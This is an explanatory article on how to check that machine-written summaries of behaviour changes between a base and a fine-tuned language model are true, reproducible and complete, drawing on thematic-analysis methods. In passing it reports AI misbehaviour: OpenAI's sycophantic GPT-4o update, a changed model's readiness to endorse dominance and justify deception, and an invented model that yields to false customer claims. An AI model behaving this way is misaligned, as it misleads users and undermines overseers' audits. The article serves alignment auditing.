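# Machine-written thematic summaries of changes in model behaviour: how to check that they are true and reproducible

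## What a thematic summary of a behaviour change is

A thematic summary of a behaviour change is a short text that lists the recurring differences between two versions of a language model. Developers often fine-tune their models (continue training them on new examples), edit single facts in their weights, or try to make them unlearn something. To find out what else such a change did, an auditor gives the same prompts to the version from before the change (the base model) and the version from after it (the changed model). There are usually too many replies, or outputs, to read, so another language model compares them and writes up the recurring differences as themes. The summary may go into an alignment audit, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, or into the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

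Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, ran such a comparison between Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and a version further trained on written-out reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the summary, which included the claim that the further-trained model "promotes disclosure and human supervision", while the base model entertains autonomy, secrecy or the acquisition of power.

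Suppose a safety team reads that line while deciding whether to let the changed model use tools with little supervision. The line should influence their decision only if the outputs really differ in this way, often enough to matter, and the words mean what the team takes them to mean. The prompts behind this line all gave a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say. The changed model wrote approvingly about supervision in response, but no output in the comparison shows whether it would accept supervision halfway through a long task. The team would also want the same line to result if someone else ran the comparison, and they would want to know whether the summary left out something worse.

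### Why auditors compare outputs without a fixed list

The usual way to check a new model version is to run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. But benchmarks detect only what their designers built them to measure, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

OpenAI has published two examples of the harm this can do. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the behaviour evaluations had generally looked good and the trial users had seemed to like the model, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model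 felt slightly off, and the company launched it anyway.

In the other case, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors more and more often, and no evaluation score fell. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company began looking into the model's verbal tics after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Nobody had counted them until then, and the count showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch. The increase was easy to measure once someone had suggested which word to count.

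Open-ended comparison is meant to find and describe changes in behaviour that nobody thought to look for, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls "unknown unknowns". Pope and colleagues make a narrower criticism of existing tests of personality and values, many of which reduce a reply to its first token, "Yes" or "No". If two models give the same first token but then justify, hedge or elaborate differently, such tests miss the difference.

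There is too much output for people to do this reading themselves. Pope and colleagues generated between 16,000 and 82,000 outputs for each pair of models and each set of prompts, cutting each one off at 112 tokens, or roughly 80 words. If every output ran to that limit, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 400 hours to read 82,000 of them. Records of AI agents at work are far longer. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, call reading every transcript of a large dataset impractical and advise people to read a well-chosen sample. They also warn that such exploration, by a person or a machine, is not rigorous evidence until someone follows it with systematic statistical analysis.

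None of this proves that a machine-written summary would have caught either of OpenAI's problems, since people noticed both. By the time of GPT-5.4, two thirds of goblin mentions came from users who had switched on a "Nerdy" personality, a setting used for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. An auditor whose prompts never used that setting would have had much less to find. The case for open-ended comparison is that it produces candidate behaviour changes with little effort, which an auditor can then test or turn into benchmarks.

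### From one output to one line of a summary

Another experiment by Pope and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. The base model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the changed model was the same model with an added instruction to answer as a believer in Hinduism would. The experimenters therefore knew in advance what a good summary should contain.

Both models received the same set of prompts, called the prompt bank. The comparison can reveal only differences that at least one of these prompts draws out. One prompt asked whether the model would say that attraction to people of the same gender is natural and OK. The base model's output was a yes, with a reference to current scientific understanding and a remark that an AI has no personal opinions. The changed model's output began with the Hindu scriptures known as the Vedas and Puranas, then moved on to dharma, or righteous conduct.

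A researcher trained in qualitative methods, which social scientists use to analyse interviews and other texts, would start by attaching codes to these replies. A code is a short label that marks one feature of a piece of text. The base model's closing remark might get the code "disclaims opinions", and the changed model's opening might get "cites Hindu scripture". When several people code thousands of outputs, they come to use the same label in different ways, so many researchers keep a codebook. It lists each code's label, its definition and a description of when to use it. *Developing research questions in conversation with the literature* reports that the methodologist Richard Boyatzis recommends including these parts. A useful entry also gives examples and exclusions. "Cites Hindu scripture" might apply when a reply bases its answer on a named text or doctrine, but not when the prompt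 asked about Hinduism. People who study the records of AI agents use something similar. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses the term rubric for a decision procedure, written in ordinary language, for classifying whether and how strongly a behaviour appears in a record.

Machine pipelines often don't use codes. In the pipeline that Pope and colleagues built, a language model reads a batch of outputs from both the changed model and the base model, then writes a hypothesis directly. A hypothesis is a single statement of how the changed model differs from the base model, specific enough to test. In this experiment, part of the hypothesis was that the changed model "answers through a Hindu-dharma lens" while the base model speaks as a neutral AI.

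That sentence will fit the outputs it came from, because its author was looking at them when writing it. A fair test needs held-out data, which are outputs that the auditor sets aside while the hypotheses are written and uses only to test them. A judge, which is a language model, reads one output at a time without being told which model produced it, and labels or scores it against the hypothesis. (Dubois and colleagues use "scanner" for any automated detector of this sort, and "autograder" is another common name for a judge.) If the scores separate the two models' outputs well, the hypothesis tracks a real difference of some kind.

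Braun and Clarke's *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, a standard starting point for the method, defines a theme as a pattern of response or meaning in the data that is important to the research question. Here, a theme is a pattern claimed to recur across many pieces of text, and a thematic summary is a list of such claims. For the Hindu persona, one claim might be "The changed model bases its moral judgements on Hindu teaching."

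A theme in a summary of model behaviour, as in psychology, needs a central idea. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* contrasts this with a mere summary of a topic. "Defers to human oversight" is a theme that somebody can check, whereas "attitudes to oversight" is only a topic. Braun and Clarke also point out that more instances do not make a theme more important. This matters in a safety audit, where one reply in a thousand that explains how to get around monitoring may belong at the top of the summary, above a formatting change that appears in every reply.

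The line about disclosure and human supervision now looks less well supported. In the full summary it rests on eleven numbered hypotheses. One of them, number 120, describes a changed model that emphasises transparency and trust and asserts its limits as an AI, but it doesn't mention human supervision. Number 64 came from prompts about a wish to avoid human monitoring, which is directly relevant, but it is not among the eleven because GPT-5 cited it under a heading about staying on topic. Pope and colleagues released all the validated hypotheses, so a reader can check the rest. But they tested only the hypotheses on held-out data, and they list a statistical test of the themes as future work. The safety team is therefore reading a language model's paraphrase of the tested hypotheses.

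### Three questions about any summary

The safety team's worries come down to three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Is the theme true of the models?
- Would another analysis find it?
- What has the summary missed?

A good answer to one question can't stand in for answers to the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a changed customer-service model differs from its base version in exactly three ways: it writes longer replies, it apologises more, and it gives in when a customer insists on something false, which is the only change that would worry a safety team.

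An analyst asks a language model to read thirty outputs and report the most striking difference. It reports that the changed model apologises more. A second run, on thirty other outputs, reports longer replies, and a third reports apologies again. The first summary is true, but it isn't repeatable because the theme depends on which outputs are sampled. It is also incomplete, since it leaves out that the changed model gives in more.

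Another analyst reads everything, but uses a judge that marks long replies as honest about uncertainty because they contain more qualifications. The resulting theme is that the changed model has become more honest about uncertainty. Ten reruns give exactly the same theme, because the changed model does write longer replies and the judge makes the same mistake each time. This is probably the most dangerous of the summaries, because it is false and reassuring, it leaves out the giving in, and the reruns look like confirmation.

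An analyst who is more worried about missing something asks for every difference, however slight, and gets forty themes. The list includes all three real changes, but the other thirty-seven themes are accidents of sampling, and a rerun replaces most of them with new ones. Someone who has only the list cannot tell which three themes are real.

### Reliability, validity and reproducibility

Researchers have older words for parts of this, and in writing about AI the words often run together.

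Reliability is a property of a measuring instrument. A judge is reliable if it gives an output the same label on a second reading, and two human coders are reliable if they give the same outputs the same labels. Agreement coefficients measure this consistency, correcting for matches expected by chance.

A label is valid if it measures what it is named for. The judge that confused length with candour was perfectly reliable, but its label had no validity. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same problem in judges in production use, which were highly consistent on repetition but strongly biased by the position of an answer.

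Using a better judge does not always help. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count falsehoods that AI agents asserted. The judge's question covered any statement that conflicted with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake was counted as asserting a falsehood. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the experimenters scored their labels in the same way, because the fault lay in the question. The error was also tied to the condition under study, so it biased the comparison. In a thematic summary, such bias is worse than random error. Random errors make a difference between two models harder to see, but collecting more outputs will make it clear again. If a judge's errors fall mostly on one model's outputs, more outputs only make a false theme look better supported.

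A thematic summary is reproducible if the same themes return when the whole analysis is repeated with new outputs and new hypotheses, perhaps written by a different analyst model. A reliable judge does not guarantee this. The analyst who read thirty outputs at a time could have had a flawless judge and still found a different theme on each run, because the variation came from the choice of which outputs to read, before any judging took place.

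None of these words covers what a summary has missed. Google DeepMind's team compared Google's Gemma-2-9b with a version that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. The resulting summary listed differences such as shorter replies with less formatting, which seemed true when the team spot-checked several of them. It did not mention the assumption about the user. Kempf and colleagues also missed the assumption using a different method, and when they rechecked their outputs, they found that the model had never stated it in response to their prompts. Checking the listed themes could not have revealed the omission. The researchers knew about it only because they knew what the model had been trained to assume.

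## Choosing a standard of validity from qualitative research

An auditor can borrow social scientists' methods for judging themes, but some of those methods rest on conflicting assumptions. Some assume that a text has a correct reading, on which careful coders will converge, and others assume that it has none. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, examined 31 papers on health promotion and found that some researchers had combined the two assumptions, apparently without noticing. These researchers treated knowledge as relative or socially constructed, then reported steps to minimise bias. An auditor makes a similar mistake by attaching an agreement score to a claim that such a score can't support.

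### Three families of thematic analysis

Braun and Clarke sort the many versions of thematic analysis into three families.

| | Coding reliability | Codebook | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a theme? | Usually a topic that researchers fix before coding or early on, then look for in the text | Usually a topic, which researchers may revise as they read | A pattern of shared meaning around one central idea |
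| Who makes it? | Whoever writes the codebook; several coders then apply it independently | A team that shares a codebook and keeps adjusting it | The researcher, by interpreting the data through coding |
| What is an error? | A label that departs from the codebook's definition | A codebook that no longer fits the material or the purpose of the study | A thin or incoherent reading, or a method that contradicts the researcher's own assumptions |
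| Should two analysts agree? | Yes, and the team measures how far they do | It helps the team work together, but it isn't the main evidence of quality | No; another researcher may well develop different themes |

Codebook approaches often go by other names, such as framework analysis, which came from applied policy research, and template analysis, which came from psychology. According to *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis*, analysts can use them whether or not they believe there is an objective reality to observe.

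The families differ most visibly when two analysts disagree. Suppose a model writes that people should be able to check its work "within reason". One analyst codes the reply as "supports oversight" and the other as "sets conditions on oversight". In a coding reliability study, this means that either someone has made a mistake or the definitions are too loose, so the team tightens the definitions and measures agreement again. A codebook team might add the second code to its list and continue coding. A reflexive analyst would treat the disagreement as a clue, perhaps to a theme about a model that accepts oversight on its own terms.

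### Topic summaries and themes

A reflexive theme has a central idea, which Braun and Clarke call its central organising concept. They compare such a theme to the head of a dandelion, where every seed attaches to the same centre. They call a heading that only collects material on one subject, such as "barriers to exercise", a topic summary. *Exploring Participants’ Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* reports a quick test from them. A theme is a topic summary if the researcher could have written it before the analysis because it matches an interview question.

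In a model comparison, the prompt bank takes the place of the interview questions. The line about disclosure and human supervision that Pope and colleagues obtained from GPT-5 appears under the heading "Agency and Oversight". The prompts came from a set of statements already sorted into 135 categories of behaviour, and some asked about avoiding human monitoring. An auditor could have written that heading in advance, so it is a topic summary. The text below it makes definite claims but joins several of them (the changed model disclaims personal goals, favours disclosure, and favours supervision) without explaining the connection.

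"Topic drift" is closer to a theme, despite its name. It comes from a second experiment, in which Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in the weights of a Llama model. The edited model often ignored the prompt and turned to unrelated material, notably the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. Most of these replies would fit a single idea, that the model drifts towards the subject matter of the edits, and few people would have thought of it before reading the outputs.

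The same summary lists "Ethical drift", a greater readiness to endorse maximising utility and dominance and to justify harm or deception. This too is a topic summary until someone checks whether the same replies show both utility maximisation and dominance, because GPT-5 did not link the first, a moral theory, to the second, a desire for power. All of these changes could express the idea that the end justifies the means.

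The heading "Reduced factuality" describes a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its examples are wrongly assigned roles, unsupported numbers and contradictions, which share little except being errors. One neighbouring heading covers blank or evasive answers, and another covers vague ones. A reflexive analyst might combine all three headings into one theme, that the changed model can no longer reliably recall facts about named people and things. That theme would be more illuminating but harder to count, and it already suggests an explanation.

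Auditors can use topic summaries. Braun and Clarke themselves recommend framework analysis to researchers who know in advance what information they need, and a safety team usually knows it needs information about deception, oversight and harm. The mistake is to present one kind of theme as the other. *Cancer genetic counseling via telegenetics and telephone* avoids this by stating that it used a codebook and that its themes are topic summaries. Auditors can make a similar disclosure in one sentence when they write up a model comparison.

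### What agreement between coders can show

O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge that some researchers consider agreement checks inappropriate or unnecessary, but argue that these checks make coding more systematic and easier to communicate. Suppose a summary reports that 12% of the changed model's replies resist oversight, compared with 4% of the base model's. If two people using the same codebook would pick out different replies, readers cannot know what the 12% refers to. Measuring agreement with a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa reveals the problem before anyone relies on the figure.

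Reflexive researchers object that agreement may show only that the coders have learned to read in the same way. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, argue that high agreement indicates only "supposedly reliable coding", because coding is subjective and the researcher's own perspective contributes to it. Some research has no place for a second coder, such as auto-ethnography, in which researchers study their own experience (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019, *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*).

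Halpin (2024), in *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding*, makes a narrower objection that holds even if coding can be accurate. Agreement among the people who wrote and revised a codebook shows that their own team can apply it, but not that an outside team could. Halpin warns that statistics collected only for this internal purpose risk creating an "illusion of rigor".

Language models make this worry more serious. Two judges that run on the same model have far more in common than two colleagues who attended the same training session, and even judges from different companies were trained on much of the same text. They may therefore agree because they make the same mistakes.

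An auditor can accept most of the objection and still measure agreement between coders. Unlike an interviewer, an auditor with access to the model can repeat the same prompt a thousand times. Once a codebook defines what counts as resisting oversight, the share of replies that qualify has a definite value, and a coder can get it wrong. The count means little unless independent coders can reproduce it, ideally coders who did not help write the codebook. The auditor still has to argue, with examples, that the label is valid.

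### Other checks, and the reporting checklists

Qualitative researchers also use checks that don't involve a coefficient, such as the audit trail, a record of the decisions that led from the raw text to the themes. For *Workplace-based learning opportunities in a South African family medicine training programme*, the researchers noted how and why they grouped codes and developed themes as they worked. Software can also keep this record. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) describes a program that merges duplicate codes two lists at a time and saves each merger with its quotations. For a model comparison, the trail should lead from each line of the summary to the hypotheses behind it, and from each hypothesis to the outputs.

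A search for negative cases is probably the most useful check for an auditor. The analyst looks for text that contradicts a theme, then narrows or drops the theme. For the line about human supervision, the analyst would look for replies in which the changed model approves of escaping supervision. The search also makes up for a weakness of the hypotheses that Pope and colleagues tested. Many of them combine several differences, so a hypothesis can pass its test while one of its clauses is false. Searching for counterexamples to each clause would reveal the error.

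In triangulation, researchers compare different sources, methods or analysts. The South African team compared two groups of participants. An auditor might use a second prompt bank or a simple word count, either of which would be better than a second language model that may share the first one's tendencies. Braun and Clarke reject triangulation for reflexive analysis. They also reject asking participants to confirm the findings, because it presupposes a fixed point outside the analysis. Participant confirmation also transfers badly to language models, because if an auditor asks the changed model whether a theme describes it correctly, the answer is only one more output to interpret.

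Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed four criteria of trustworthiness in the 1980s that many qualitative researchers still use in place of the usual scientific ones. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, adapt them to work done with a language model:

- **Credibility** is whether the findings are a believable account of the data. The researchers must know the data well enough to correct the model, and must consider how its output has influenced their own reading.
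- **Transferability** is whether readers can judge if the findings apply elsewhere. They need to know the context, the exact model, the prompts and what people contributed.
- **Dependability** is whether an outsider could follow the process. The audit trail must therefore include the exchanges with the model and every change that people made to its output.
- **Confirmability** is whether the findings come from the data and not from the analyst's preferences. Colleagues should question the model's influence as well as the researcher's.

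Journals often also ask for a reporting checklist. The best known are COREQ, a list of 32 items for studies that use interviews and focus groups, and SRQR, a more general set of standards. Braun and Clarke object that COREQ covers both "researcher bias", which implies a distortion of objective knowledge, and reflexivity, which implies that no knowledge is independent of the researcher. They reviewed both lists item by item, kept or reworked what suited reflexive analysis, and dropped the rest. The resulting Reflexive Thematic Analysis Reporting Guidelines also list practices to avoid. Braun and Clarke call them guidance rather than a checklist because some items will not apply to a given study, and they warn that following them unthinkingly won't improve a report.

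COREQ can be an awkward fit for machine analysis. When De Paoli tried to fill it in for an analysis by GPT-4o, he entered "1 hybrid artificial system" as the number of coders, meaning himself and the model together. He also points to a published plan for extending COREQ to language models. A completed form helps readers see how someone did the analysis, but it doesn't guarantee that the themes are true.

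### The dispute over machine analysts

Braun and Clarke also co-wrote an open letter, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. The signatories reject the use of generative AI in every phase of reflexive work, including initial coding. Glessmer (2026) lists their three arguments in a blog post: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs humans to do it, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content for it. Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, reached a similar conclusion about qualitative research in general, partly because nobody can see how such systems arrive at their output.

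De Paoli replied that the first argument turns a practical question into a metaphysical one. He would instead test whether a person and a model together can produce an analysis close enough to a human one. Jowsey had also led a test in which Microsoft's Copilot analysed five open datasets and did badly. One dataset contained interviews with 21 practitioners and 12 parents who had traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot ignored the practitioners and made up seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli reanalysed the same interviews with GPT-4o, giving it one interview and one step at a time, and got themes for both groups. He checked 21 of the 273 quotations and traced all 21 to the transcripts.

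The rerun is good evidence that the way the experimenters used Copilot contributed a lot to its failure, but weaker evidence that the new analysis was sound. De Paoli matched its themes to the human ones himself, mainly by their labels. Finding no invented quotations in a sample of 21 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, and in four of the 21 the model had left out some of the speaker's words. Such omissions may be acceptable in an essay, but an audit relies on quotations as evidence.

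Other critics of the letter agree with more of it. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares its concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm, but denies that they justify a complete ban. She thinks the important question is who has authority over the interpretation, so she distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, fear that outright rejection would cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that "generative AI" covers many different models, some of which are open and can be configured by scholars.

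Much of this dispute is about what people's accounts of their lives mean, and a language model's outputs are not such accounts. The letter's argument about method applies only to approaches that require a subjective, reflexive researcher, so it doesn't count against a judge that labels replies by a codebook, but it does matter for a summary that goes beyond labelling. The argument about environmental and labour harms applies to any use. Jowsey and colleagues would not accept a language model as the interpreter, and Greenhalgh would want to know who held authority over the interpretation, so a summary that GPT-5 wrote and nobody revised would satisfy neither.

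### Scoring the quality of a theme

Readers need a way to tell good themes from bad ones, whoever writes them. Martinez Montes and colleagues turned Braun and Clarke's advice into a rubric with eight criteria, each scored from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

| Criterion | What earns a 4 |
|---|---|
| Central organising concept | One clear idea ties all the data and codes together |
| Relevance | The theme captures something important to the research question |
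| Boundaries | It does not overlap with other themes |
| Data support | Sufficient and varied evidence backs it |
| Definition | The definition gives the central idea, its limits and what is distinctive about it |
| Name | The name is informative, short and catchy |
| Contribution | The theme adds something to the analysis that the others don't |
| Subthemes, if any | Each shows a separate side of the central idea |

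In a trial of the rubric, several language models coded 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers and built themes from the codes. Three experts then used the rubric to score the nine themes from the most promising combination of models. "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary" got 3s and 4s throughout. "Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership" got 1 for both its central concept and its boundaries, and the experts wanted to fold it into another theme. Its name reads like a topic summary, and its low scores suggest that the rubric can identify topic summaries.

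The scores don't show how language models compare with people at writing themes, because the experts didn't score any themes written by people. Before the scoring, the researchers had discarded four other sets of themes and had instructed the models to check their initial themes against the rubric's "excellent" column. All the evaluators were co-authors of the paper, though they did not help design the study or the prompts.

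In a direct comparison of codes, four evaluators looked at human and machine codes for 24 interview segments without knowing which were which, and preferred the machine's in 58 of 95 judgements (61%). That lead is less secure than it looks. One evaluator chose the machine's codes 20 times out of 23, while another chose them only 10 times out of 24. Counted by segment, the machine won a majority in 12, the human coders won in 6, and 6 were tied. If each side had been equally likely to win each of the 18 untied segments, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Martinez Montes and colleagues suggest that the machine's polished wording may have helped it.

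In a separate round, evaluators scored machine codes against a similar rubric. The lowest average score, 2.59 out of 4, was for balancing surface meaning with deeper meaning. The researchers saw this as a limit of the models, but their prompt had asked for "semantic" coding, which means coding the surface meaning, so the prompt may explain part of the result. The highest average, 3.21, was for the models' explanations of why they chose each passage. Evaluators warned that a persuasive explanation could hide a weak code. The same danger exists in any audit trail where the model writes its own reasons.

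An auditor can use the rubric to improve a summary. "Agency and Oversight", for instance, would lose marks for its boundaries, because it covers disclosure and secrecy while the next heading covers honesty and deception. But only the data support criterion concerns whether a theme is true. In the invented customer-service example, a judge mistook the model's longer replies for honesty about uncertainty. The resulting theme could score close to full marks, because it has a clear central idea, a good name and obvious relevance, and the mislabelled replies would even seem to support it.

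### Matching the standard to the claim

Most summaries contain more than one kind of claim, so no single tradition will cover them. When GPT-5 wrote that the edited Llama model "more often" endorses dominance, it was comparing two rates. That claim should meet the standards of the coding reliability family, with a codebook entry for endorsing dominance and measured agreement between coders who apply it without knowing which model wrote each reply. The theme can come from a person or a language model, as long as other people can repeat the count.

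Grouping such claims under headings requires a less strict standard than the claims themselves, because there is usually more than one sensible way to group them. The codebook family's standard is enough. It requires that the headings serve the purpose of the audit and that a record show which findings went under which heading.

Explanations need a different standard. The edited model often responded to prompts as if they were questionnaires, with diagnostic labels and rating scales. Pope and colleagues suggest that the structured questions used to make the edits caused this. A higher agreement score on the questionnaire-like replies would not make this explanation more likely, because the same replies would also fit the explanation that ten edits in a row had damaged the model, so that it fell back on stock formats. Repeating the edits with plain statements instead of questions would help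 decide between the two.

An explanation like this needs a named person to take responsibility for it. Readers can ask that person which alternatives they considered and what result would change their mind. A language model would produce answers too, but these would be newly generated text that might not describe how it reached its conclusion. It would also bear no responsibility if the explanation misled a safety team.

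Reflexive researchers are right that an analyst should declare their own position. Pope and colleagues, for example, knew which facts they had edited when they traced the changed model's digressions to those edits. That knowledge made the explanation possible, but it could also have led them to notice every mention of Albania and overlook digressions to other places. But auditors should not adopt the reflexive view that an interpretation can never be inaccurate, because something in the editing caused the model's behaviour and an analyst can name the wrong cause.

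## Producing the summary from model outputs

An analyst can name the wrong cause late in the process, but the choice of prompts, the length of the outputs or the wording of an instruction may already have introduced other mistakes. These earlier mistakes are hard to spot in a finished summary.

Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues developed the basic method in 2022. A language model proposes descriptions of how two collections of text differ, and the researchers keep the descriptions that best distinguish the collections. In their 2023 version, the user also states a goal to focus the descriptions on a particular question. Pope and colleagues use the same idea to compare a base model with a changed model. They published nearly all their settings and instructions, so readers can examine the pipeline for places where errors could enter.

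### From prompts to paired outputs

The pipeline starts from a bank of prompts, and Pope and colleagues used three such banks. Persona, the source of the line about human supervision, contains statements sorted into categories, with 1,000 in each. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. BOLD has the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish.

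The next step sorts the prompts into 200 groups on similar subjects, called contexts. Persona's 135 categories serve as its contexts. For the other two banks, an embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the k-means clustering algorithm then divides the prompts into 15 groups for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD. The prompts are grouped because a hypothesis based on a single prompt might describe a quirk of that prompt, while a specific change would be hard to notice in a mixture of every subject. Someone has to choose the number of k-means groups, and if a group is too broad, a change that affects only questions about vaccines can go unnoticed among other medical questions.

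Both models then respond to the same prompts under the same decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next token. Pope and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens, which together made up the last 5% of the probability, and sampled from the rest in proportion to their probability (a temperature of 1.0). They also rounded the models' weights to 8 bits to save memory, so they compared slightly altered copies of the two models. They cut every output short, so a reply that describes a scam to warn against it might end before the warning.

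Processing the outputs can even create a difference between them. The Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning works through a problem before it answers. Pope and colleagues let it reason for up to 196 tokens, then deleted the reasoning from the output. One accepted hypothesis mentions a tag that marks the end of the reasoning, so some of it apparently remained. The final table includes a theme about this model displaying its reasoning step by step, which may partly result from the incomplete deletion.

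### From paired outputs to hypotheses

The pipeline splits the outputs by prompt, so all the outputs from one prompt are either held out or not. This matters most for TruthfulQA, which has so few questions that each model had to answer each one 20 to 100 times. If the pipeline had split individual outputs at random, near-identical answers to the question about watermelon seeds would have appeared in both sets, and a hypothesis that described only those answers could have passed its test.

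For each context, GPT-5 reads 20 outputs from each model and writes one hypothesis of at most 100 words. The hypothesis cannot include a behaviour that doesn't occur in those outputs. Pope and colleagues also tried 10 and 30 outputs and found little difference. On the Persona prompts, 114, 117 and 111 of the 135 hypotheses about the reasoning-trained model passed with 10, 20 and 30 outputs respectively. But this experiment measured how well the hypotheses distinguished the models, not whether they captured rare behaviour.

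The wording of the instructions also affects what the summary includes. GPT-5 was told to concentrate on differences in content and meaning "more than stylistic or formatting differences". This is sensible for finding changes in values, but it makes even a large formatting change less likely to appear in the summary.

Once ten hypotheses exist, GPT-5 also periodically summarises the themes they have covered, and the pipeline adds a request to look for something else. The request reduces overlap between hypotheses, but slightly fewer pass. For the reasoning-trained model, 117 passed with the request and 124 without it. Because GPT-5 is told to look beyond themes already covered, the number of hypotheses that mention a change is a poor guide to how widespread the change is.

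A cheaper model from the Qwen family then scores held-out outputs against each hypothesis, and the pipeline drops hypotheses whose scores don't separate the two models. For the reasoning-trained model, an average of 146 of the 200 hypotheses remained.

### From hypotheses to themes

GPT-5 next receives the accepted hypotheses from all three banks, each with its number, but none of the outputs. Its instructions are to find patterns that recur across several hypotheses, group them into categories and cite the hypotheses behind each pattern. The result is a table of themes.

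The citations let readers trace each theme to its hypotheses, but counting them exaggerates the support. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, GPT-5 wrote 18 themes that cite only ten distinct hypotheses, and 13 of the themes cite hypothesis 41. Two themes, "Temporal and numeric errors" and "Crisp but unsupported numerics", are nearly the same. Another, "Offensive or threatening content appears", cites one hypothesis, which reports one threatening quotation. A safety team would want to know about that quotation, but it isn't a recurring pattern.

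### Clustering the differences instead of the prompts

Pope and colleagues group the prompts before any model reads the outputs. Other designs find differences first and group them afterwards.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) shows GPT-4o the replies of two models, usually to five prompts at a time, and asks for five to ten axes on which the models differ, such as formal to friendly. A clustering program groups similar axes, then GPT-4o removes duplicates and cuts the list to a set maximum. The instructions exclude any axis that combines several concepts, so the results are easier to interpret than the long hypotheses in the pipeline of Pope and colleagues. VibeCheck then looks for new axes using the prompts where the existing axes failed to tell the models apart.

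The choice of analyst model can create a blind spot in this design. Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck on answers by ChatGPT and by people, which 200 human annotators had already compared. The annotators had noticed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts, but VibeCheck missed this. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the analyst model, GPT-4o, was the cause, because GPT models have this weakness themselves.

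In Kempf and colleagues' baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two models' replies to each prompt. Before clustering these differences, the program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. Gemini turns each cluster into one hypothesis, and a majority vote decides which model it is about. If neither model accounts for at least 65% of the differences in a cluster, the program discards the cluster.

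Suppose a cluster contains 40 remarks about a confident tone. The rule keeps the cluster if 26 of them concern the changed model, but drops it if 25 do. This removes noise, but it can also remove a real change that goes in opposite directions on different subjects. For example, if a model became more confident about medicine and less confident about law, the method might produce no hypothesis about confidence.

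Reading every prompt helps when the behaviour is rare. Kempf and colleagues examined a Qwen model that had become harmful after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. It gave harmful advice on only 3.4% of held-out prompts. A random batch of 20 such prompts would contain no example about half the time (0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50), whereas 1,000 prompts would contain about 34. Grouping prompts by subject narrows this gap, since a group of requests for advice would contain more examples than a random batch.

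A language model can also list the notable features of each output without seeing the other model's reply. The auditor then clusters the features and compares how often each kind occurs in the two models' outputs. The auditor can reuse the lists to compare a third version of the model. But some differences are obvious only side by side, so the lists may miss a slightly warmer tone in one model.

### Selecting features that differ

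Researchers can find candidate differences with a sparse autoencoder instead of asking a language model for them. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to translate a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed model outputs through a "reader" model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose sparse autoencoder has 65,536 features. The reader doesn't have to be one of the models being compared, so an auditor needs only their outputs. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share of each model's outputs that activated it, then ranked the features by the difference in share between models. A language model wrote new labels for the top 200 features, and another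 step condensed those labels into at most ten hypotheses. Pipelines that used only language models cost two to eight times as much.

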